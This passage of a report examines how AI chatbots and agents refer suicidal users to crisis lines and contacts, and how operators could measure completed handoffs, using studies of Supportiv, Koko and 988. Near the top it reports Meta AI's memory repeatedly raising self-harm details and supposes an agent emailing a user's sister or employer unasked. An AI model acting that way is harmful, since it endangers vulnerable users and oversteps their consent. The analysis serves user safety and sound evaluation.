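Memory can also do harm. In its assessment of Meta AI, Common Sense Media found that the chatbot's memory focused on details such as self-harm and extreme weight-loss goals, and that the chatbot brought them up repeatedly. Saltz and Leibowicz add that memory can carry delusions from one conversation to the next and deepen a user's dependence on the chatbot. Daily reminders of a crisis may also make it harder for someone to move on.

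### Agents that can write first

Until recently, most chatbots responded only when a user prompted them. Personal agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks for a user, can now browse the web or send email through accounts the user has connected, without a prompt each time.

An agent like this can already write to the man in Ohio on Wednesday morning. It could also do some of the work that stops people from following up a referral, such as finding a clinic with a free appointment and drafting the email to request it. The trials of caring contacts give some reason to test a check-in, although most of the patients in them had already been in hospital care. No operator appears to have announced a crisis check-in by an agent or published a trial of one.

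An agent that can send email from the user's account could also tell his sister about the conversation without asking him, or tell his employer by mistake. An operator could reduce these risks by getting his permission for each kind of message and letting him approve any message to someone else before the agent sends it.

Dependence is harder to avoid, because regular check-ins may make the agent his main source of comfort unless they direct him towards somebody else.

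### A moderator in the room

Software can hand a case to someone the user meets. Supportiv, an American service, runs anonymous text chats where people with similar troubles support one another in small groups led by a trained moderator. Shukla, Balaji and colleagues, who all work or have worked for Supportiv, examined 169,181 of these chats from 2024 in *Effectiveness of Hybrid AI and Human Suicide Detection Within Digital Peer Support* (2026).

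When the software flags a possible risk, the moderator can ask, "Do you want to kill yourself right now?" If the answer is ambiguous, the moderator asks whether the person can commit to staying safe for the next 24 hours. Anyone who answers yes to the first question, or can't make that commitment, leaves the group and sees a page of links to crisis lines and emergency services.

Supportiv's moderators began this assessment an average of 71 seconds after the software's flag in the cases they judged to involve active suicidal thoughts. By comparison, OpenAI aims to review a Trusted Contact case in under an hour. Supportiv's moderators then took an average of 245 seconds to share the crisis resources after their last assessment question. The standard deviation was 557 seconds, so a few people probably waited much longer than the rest.

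Shukla and colleagues attribute the four minutes to moderators and other members, who often kept talking to the person, giving the moderator time to confirm the risk and calm the situation. They suggest that this may make people more open to the resources. That is plausible, but they report no data on whether anyone contacted a crisis line. Despite the trained moderator, the referral was a cold transfer, and the service's anonymity made it hard to check on anyone the next day.

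The software caught 87.5% of the cases that moderators identified, but moderators confirmed only 46.1% of its flags. Both figures are measured against the moderators' judgment, so a suicidal user missed by both the software and the moderators would count as a correct result. Supportiv accepted many false flags to avoid missing people, which is sensible when a moderator is already present and can check with one question.

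A much smaller share of the same detector's flags would be correct on a general-purpose chatbot, where suicidal users are rarer. Moderators identified suicidal thoughts in about 8.5% of Supportiv's chats. (The paper's lower figure of 3.19% is a share of user visits.) If the detector screened a million people of whom 0.15% were at risk, OpenAI's estimate for ChatGPT, it would flag about 96,000 people, of whom roughly 1,300 (1.4%) would actually be at risk.

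OpenAI's and Meta's detectors may be far more accurate, but the calculation shows why human review before an alert is important. Their reviewers also seem to have a harder task than Supportiv's moderators, since neither company says they ask the user anything. The chatbot could help by asking the user about intent and safety before a reviewer sees the case.

### Unsafe contacts and people who stop talking

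The harm from a false alarm depends on who receives it. An unneeded text from a sister may be awkward, but an unneeded police visit can be dangerous. A late or missing alert is harmful too, particularly if the user or a parent was counting on it. The October report that some of ChatGPT's alerts about teenagers had not reached parents is a reason not to treat these features as a safety net.

Choosing the contact in advance makes an unsafe alert less likely but can't rule one out. A partner chosen as the contact may later become the reason for a crisis, and the user may not think to change the setting. An occasional reminder to review the choice would help. A second contact would also help if the first can't be reached, but OpenAI allows only one.

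Alerts could also make people say less. Some hotline callers hide how suicidal they are because they fear a police visit. Trusted Contact seems less likely to have this effect, since users choose to sign up and can withdraw. Meta's planned reports to emergency services could affect far more people, because Meta announced them for adults as well as teenagers and did not mention a sign-up.

No company appears to have published data on whether its users became more guarded after it began sending alerts. A company's own records could be misleading, because a teenager who doesn't want her parents alerted can switch to another company's chatbot. The first company would then see fewer warning signs and might conclude that its users were doing better.

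## How the quality of a handoff could be measured

Operators can count alerts, banners and taps without learning whether any user spoke to another person. At Supportiv, a peer-support service, moderators referred 5,472 users with active suicidal thoughts to crisis care in 2024, but Shukla and colleagues don't report how many of them used the links. The notification counts that California will require from 2027 also won't show whether users reached anyone. Scripted tests such as VERA-MH can assess what a chatbot offers, and persistence scores measure how often it repeats the offer, but neither involves a real person who might accept.

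A fuller measure would follow users at risk through seven steps. The product recognises the risk and offers suitable help. The user accepts the offer, reaches the service and talks to someone there. Later they get any further care they need and end up safer than they would otherwise have been.

### Multiplying the rates

The rate for each step is the share of people who completed the step before it and went on to complete this one. Multiplying the first five rates gives the share of all users at risk who complete a handoff:

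completed handoffs = risk recognised × help offered × offer accepted × contact made × conversation held

The table follows 1,000 users at risk. The rates are made up for illustration, though the last one is close to GAO's figure for the share of 988 calls that counsellors answered in September 2025.

| Step | Rate among users who got this far | Users remaining |
|---|---|---|
| At risk | – | 1,000 |
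| Risk recognised | 80% | 800 |
| Suitable help offered | 100% | 800 |
| Offer accepted | 25% | 200 |
| Contact made | 60% | 120 |
| Conversation held | 90% | 108 |

This operator could truthfully report that it offers help to every user it recognises as suicidal, but only 10.8% of users at risk speak to anyone. The offer rate cannot go any higher. Raising recognition by ten percentage points would add about 14 conversations, and raising acceptance by the same amount would add about 43.

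The real gain from acceptance would probably be smaller, because people who need persuading are less likely to follow through. Among those in Koko's barrier-message group who replied, 69.0% of the people who had said they were very likely to use a crisis service later reported doing so, compared with 43.3% of the rest.

The formula stops at the conversation because some people need no further care. Safety requires a separate comparison because some users feel better after a night's sleep without contacting anyone, while others speak to a counsellor and remain in as much danger as before. An operator should therefore measure safety among all 1,000 users, not only the 108 who got through.

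### What to count at each step

| Step | Definition | Data source | How an operator could game it | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk recognised | Share of users at risk whom the product identifies | Clinicians' review of sampled chats, including unflagged ones | Count only explicit statements as risk | Reviewers read private chats, mostly by people not at risk |
| Suitable help offered | Share of recognised users offered help that is open, reachable and fits what they have said | Transcripts scored against a checklist | Attach a long list of services to every reply | Judging the fit requires details of the user's life |
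| Offer accepted | Share of those offered help who agree to use it or open the link | Chat text and taps | Make the button hard to avoid | The log marks the user as possibly suicidal |
| Contact made | Share of those who accept who reach the service's queue or the person named | Crisis line's totals; user's own report | Count every dialled call, including accidental ones | The crisis line learns that a chatbot sent the user |
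| Conversation held | Share of contacts in which the user and a helper discuss the problem | Crisis line's records; user's own report | Count calls that end after the greeting | The crisis line releases information about its conversations |
| Later care reached | Share of those who need further care who get it within 7 and 30 days | Survey or health records, with consent | Count any appointment, however unrelated | Someone links a chat to a medical record |
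| Person safer | Difference in suicidal thoughts or self-harm between comparable groups | Standard questionnaires; hospital and death records | Survey only satisfied users | Someone keeps a record of the user's suicidal thoughts over time |

A rate based only on flagged users can overstate how well the software recognises risk, because it leaves out the users the software missed, who get no referral. Koko's classifiers found 64% of the posts that trained coders had labelled as a possible crisis. An operator has to review unflagged chats to estimate how many people the software misses. If 0.15% of users were at risk and the software missed a fifth of them, reviewers would find about three missed users in every 10,000 they checked at random. Sampling more heavily from chats that nearly triggered a flag, and adjusting the totals for the uneven sampling, would expose fewer unrelated conversations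 to reviewers.

An operator could assess the offer by reusing measures from the audit by Nepal and colleagues, such as whether a reply names a specific service and asks about safety. A suitable service also has to be one the person can use, so a phone line is a poor offer to someone who can't speak aloud.

Measuring contact and conversation separately shows who has to fix a problem. The 988 network counts a contact as abandoned if the person disconnects after the system has sent them to a centre but before a counsellor answers. In September 2025, the share of calls answered ranged from about 57% in one state to 100% in others. The average wait for a text reply ranged from 44 seconds in the best month to more than 12 minutes in the worst. Two operators with identical referrals could therefore have quite different completion rates if their users live in different places.

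Crisis lines can't count a user who texts his sister instead of contacting them. If AI operators report only crisis-line contacts, they will have a reason to push hotlines even when a relative would be a better choice. They should also report contact with any other suitable person, and state how much of that figure depends on users' own accounts.

### Measures that emergency and health services use

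NENA recommends that 911 centres count the calls they divert to 988, the calls that 988 sends back, and the calls that start at 988 and move to 911. A call that comes back suggests that the first transfer was a mistake. Crisis lines could likewise count the chatbot users they have to redirect. This would help the chatbot's operator find referrals that look fine in a transcript but send people to the wrong service. NENA also suggests tracking how long transfers take and how long callers spend on hold.

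The nearest model for measuring later care is *Follow-Up After Emergency Department Visit for Mental Illness (FUM)*, from the National Committee for Quality Assurance (NCQA), which sets performance measures for American health plans. FUM is the share of emergency visits for mental illness or self-harm that are followed by a mental health service within 7 days and within 30 days. In 2022, NCQA's national averages for different types of plan ranged from 32.8% to 47.2% at 7 days and from 47.5% to 63.1% at 30 days. These patients had insurance and had already seen a clinician, so a chatbot operator has reason to doubt its own figure if it is much higher.

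NCQA's *Proposed Changes to Existing Measures for HEDIS MY 2025*, a consultation draft from 2024, counts at most one visit per person in any 31-day period. A similar rule for chatbots would prevent one user who mentions suicide in 40 chats from being counted as 40 people.

Another of the draft's rules excludes anyone who dies during the year or is admitted to hospital within 30 days. This would be a bad rule for a chatbot operator to copy, because it would remove the operator's worst failures from the score, along with some users who reached the right place. A health plan may have good reason to use it, since a patient in hospital can't attend an outpatient appointment.

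The draft also shows how much a definition can change a score. When NCQA tested broader lists of eligible patients and of services that count as follow-up, average scores rose by 17% to 19% for Medicare plans and fell by 6% to 7% for commercial plans, although the care patients received had not changed. An operator should publish its definitions and, whenever it changes them, recalculate old results.

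NCQA acknowledges that few studies directly link follow-up after these emergency visits to better outcomes. Its web page cites a study in which patients without aftercare had six times the odds of returning to the emergency department within two months. Those patients may also have differed in other ways, so the lack of aftercare may not have caused their return.

### Whether a complete handoff note is enough

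If an operator builds a live connection to a crisis line, it will also need to judge the quality of the information it passes on. Hospitals have experience with this because doctors hand over patients at every change of shift. One well-studied format, I-PASS, covers how ill the patient is, a summary, a list of actions and a plan for what might go wrong. The receiver then repeats back the main points. A crisis summary could cover how urgent the danger is, what the user wants, what they have agreed to do, and what would make the situation worse. The counsellor could then check this summary with the user, who may want to correct it.

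Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*, used printed documents and audio recordings to score handoffs in nine hospitals. After the hospitals introduced the I-PASS handoff program and trained their staff, doctors included each of nine written items and five spoken items more often. Medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and spoken handoffs did not take noticeably longer. The study compared the hospitals before and after the change, so other improvements could explain some of the fall in errors.

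Better notes don't always lead to measurably better outcomes. Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, examined 705 handoffs and found lasting improvement in eight of nine items, but no significant change in outcomes such as hospital readmission. *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, a review by the federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, identified two randomised trials of I-PASS, and neither found a significant effect on patient outcomes. According to the review, some of the outcomes, such as length of stay, were too crude to detect a modest benefit.

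AHRQ found no single outcome that researchers use to judge handoffs, partly because an injury involving a bad handoff usually has other causes too. For chatbots, a checklist score would be a reasonable way to catch missing information, but evaluators should still ask the counsellor whether the note was accurate and the user whether they had to start over.

### When most users do not reply

Surveys can reach people whom a crisis line's records miss, but the results are very uncertain when many people don't reply. Of the 775 people Koko assigned to its barrier-message group, about 159 later said they had used a service, and 450 did not reply.

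If none of the 450 people who did not reply had used a service, the true rate would be 159 ÷ 775, or 20.5%. If all of them had, it would be (159 + 450) ÷ 775, or 78.6%. The gap between these limits equals the share of people who did not reply, 58.1%. Recruiting more users would not narrow it unless a larger share of them replied. Both limits assume that everyone who replied told the truth.

The same calculation puts the control group between 16.1% and 75.5%. Without any assumption about the silent users, the messages could have done anything from lowering service use by 55 percentage points to raising it by 62. Neither extreme is plausible, but any narrower range depends on an assumption about the silent users. If those in the barrier-message group were at least half as likely to use a service as the users who replied, but no more likely, that group's rate would lie between 35% and 49%.

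Jaroszewski and colleagues partly addressed this by filling in the missing answers statistically. They created 1,000 completed versions of the data and got nearly the same result. This method assumes that silent users behaved like responders with the same recorded characteristics, such as risk level, but those characteristics can't show whether someone stayed silent out of embarrassment at not having called.

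A better remedy is to try much harder to reach a random sample of the silent users. Suppose Koko had chosen 90 of the 450 at random, reached 72 of them, and found that 18 had used a service. The rate among the 90 would be between 20% (if none of the 18 not reached had used one) and 40% (if all had). Applying those limits to all 450 would put the overall rate between about 32% and 44%, before allowing for sampling error. Users would need to agree in advance to more than one attempt, since repeated messages could expose or upset them.

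### How many users a trial needs

Suppose that 16% of users contact a service after an ordinary referral and an operator hopes that a new message will raise this to 20%. A trial with 80% power would detect a real difference of that size four times out of five. At the usual 5% significance threshold, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

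where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. With 0.16 and 0.20, this comes to about 1,450 people per group, or 2,900 in all. Koko's groups were little more than half that size, so its trial had only about a 54% chance of detecting such a difference. To detect a rise from 16% to 18%, an operator would need about 5,500 people per group.

These figures count only people whose outcomes are known. At Koko's reply rate of 41.3%, the operator would have to enrol about 3,500 people per group to get 1,450 answers, and the minority who reply could still be unrepresentative of the group.

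Deaths are too rare to be a useful outcome measure in most trials. If 0.5% of users in a high-risk group died by suicide within six months, a trial would need about 70,000 people per group to detect a fall to 0.4%. Researchers can count deaths without a survey. *Impact of Alcohol Intoxication on Mortality and Emergency Department Resource Use* did so by linking emergency visits in the Canadian province of Alberta to official death records. A chatbot operator would need users' legal identities to do the same, and users who chose a chatbot because it was anonymous may not want to provide them.

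### Comparing two referral messages

The easiest trial for an operator to run would randomly show one of two acceptable messages to users who disclose suicidal thoughts. One group might see the crisis line's details, and the other the same details followed by a question about what makes it hard to call. Everyone would get a referral, and the assistant should respond the same way in both groups if someone is in immediate danger.

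The operator should randomise users when they first disclose a crisis. Koko, using a tool it normally used to test features such as the colour scheme, randomised users when they opened an account, so most of them never entered the study. The operator should also publish which main outcome it will measure before the trial begins, and count every randomised user in the result, including those who close the app when they see the message.

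### Anonymous codes shared with crisis lines

Jaroszewski and colleagues recommend replacing users' own reports with objective data where possible, and mention cookies as one option. A cookie could track someone from a conversation about suicide to a crisis line's website. A code shared by everyone who sees the same message in the same week would reveal less, because it would identify the message but not the person.

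Tapping the link could open a text that already contains the code or, for web chat, the link itself could contain it. The user should see a short explanation and be able to remove the code. At the end of the week, the crisis line would send an independent research team the total number of conversations for each code, leaving out any total small enough to identify someone. The team would divide each total by the number of users who saw the message linked to that code.

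Some people will remove the code or dial the number on another phone, so their contact won't be counted. If this happens to half of the people who make contact in each group, rates of 16% and 20% will appear as 8% and 10%. The comparison would still be fair, but the trial would need about 3,200 people per group instead of 1,450. The comparison would be misleading if one message made people more likely to use the link and the other made them more likely to dial.

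Phone calls are a bigger problem, because they make up about 68% of contacts with 988 and a caller can't easily carry a code. Counsellors could ask callers how they heard about the line, once it is safe. Adding a question to the survey people complete before a web chat might put some of them off. Federal officials told GAO that shortening this survey was one reason contacts had increased.

Crisis lines would also benefit from such a project. Pew Charitable Trusts points out that 988 centres lack good data on the support people receive and how they do afterwards. But 71% of the centres that answered a federal survey reported staffing problems, so the operator should pay for the extra work.

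### Check-ins that users choose

To find out whether users later received care and were safe, somebody has to ask them. Before the chat ends, the assistant could offer to send a single message the next day with two questions: "Did you talk to anyone?" and "Do you feel safer, less safe or about the same?" The answers to the first should include friends and relatives as well as crisis lines. Anyone who feels less safe needs an immediate way to reach a person.

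John Draper, who helped run the crisis-line network before it became 988, has proposed a way to report follow-up that would suit these check-ins. In *988's Vital Missing Piece*, he says he wants crisis centres to publish how many people they offered follow-up, how many accepted and how many received it, along with the number of contacts and the results. He cites a 2024 survey in which nearly 22% of 988 callers in 31 states received follow-up, although none of the 21 state dashboards the surveyors examined showed it. The company that published his article sells software for tracking follow-up, but the proposal is still sensible, because an operator that reported only the number of check-ins it sent would hide how many people had refused.

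Consent may improve the reply rate. *Enhanced psychosocial assessment and rapid follow-up care* reports a pilot trial in which researchers completed a first assessment with 87% of patients who had come to emergency departments with self-harm or suicidal thoughts, and a second with 66% six months later. These patients had agreed to join a trial and had met staff in person, so a chatbot would probably get follow-up responses from a smaller share of its users.

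The same trial shows why a check-in needs a comparison group. Among patients given the new treatment, 37 of 38 had suicidal thoughts when assessed soon after it began, and 15 of 29 had them at six months. The proportion also fell among patients who received usual care, from eight of ten to four of seven. The numbers are tiny, but an operator that surveyed only the people it had referred might see a similar improvement and wrongly credit the referral.

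Researchers who want more than two questions can use established scales. *Recent Interventions for Acute Suicidality Delivered in the Emergency Department* found that seven of nine studies used validated measures, most often the Columbia, Beck and Montgomery-Åsberg scales. Safety should have its own question, because when Varadarajan and colleagues compared how much people valued different goals with how often AI helped them achieve each one, they found the largest shortfall in staying safe from suicidal or self-harm urges.

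The check-in could also change the result, since a message the next day may prompt someone to call. In a trial of referral wording, both groups should get the same check-in at the same time. To test the check-in itself, the operator could send it to a random half of the users who agree and survey all of them a month later.

### Consent and ethics review

The Social Science Research Council warns that people in crisis may be unable to read or fully understand a platform's terms of service. A line in those terms is therefore weak evidence that a suicidal user agreed to an experiment. Operators could invite all users to join crisis research when they set up an account, and let them withdraw at any time. But volunteers may differ from the people who most need help.

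An ethics board might reasonably accept a trial comparing two ordinary referral messages without asking each user for consent at the moment of crisis, if the operator explained its research publicly and collected only group totals. The operator should always get the user's permission before sending a next-day message, linking to their health records, or using their answers to train a model. Refusing must not affect the help the user gets.

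A review board needs to see the plan before the experiment starts. In the Koko trial, Harvard's board approved the analysis of existing anonymous data. Supportiv's study used chats from 2024, and its board approved it in January 2026. A board that reviews the use of old data can protect users' privacy, but it can't change what they experienced. For a new trial, people outside the company should also check the results as they come in and be able to stop the trial if one message appears to do harm.

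### Needless referrals and users who leave

An operator could raise several of these rates by sending everyone who mentions sadness to a crisis line, so it should publish the number of referrals per 1,000 conversations and the share that reviewers judge unnecessary. Crisis lines could report the share of chatbot referrals they had to redirect and whether waiting times rose. If the operator offers live transfers, it should also count those that started without a clear yes from the user, since a quarter of the people Varadarajan and colleagues surveyed ranked immediate connection to a human as the worst reply.

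Users who leave after a referral are harder to classify. They may have gone to make the call, or they may have given up. One frustrated respondent in the study by Ajmani and colleagues gave up and went to bed. The operator should record how many people send nothing more after the referral, compare the numbers for different messages, and use codes and voluntary check-ins to learn where some of them went.

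Excluding these users can make the worse message look better. Suppose 1,000 people see a blunt referral and 300 leave at once. Of the 700 who stay, 140 (20%) accept help. Another 1,000 see a gentler message and only 100 leave. Of the 900 who stay, 153 (17%) accept. The blunt message has the higher acceptance rate among those who stayed, but the gentler one led to 13 more acceptances overall. The blunt message would still be better if more than 13 of the extra 200 people who left went straight to a crisis line, which could be learned only from the crisis line's totals or from the users themselves.
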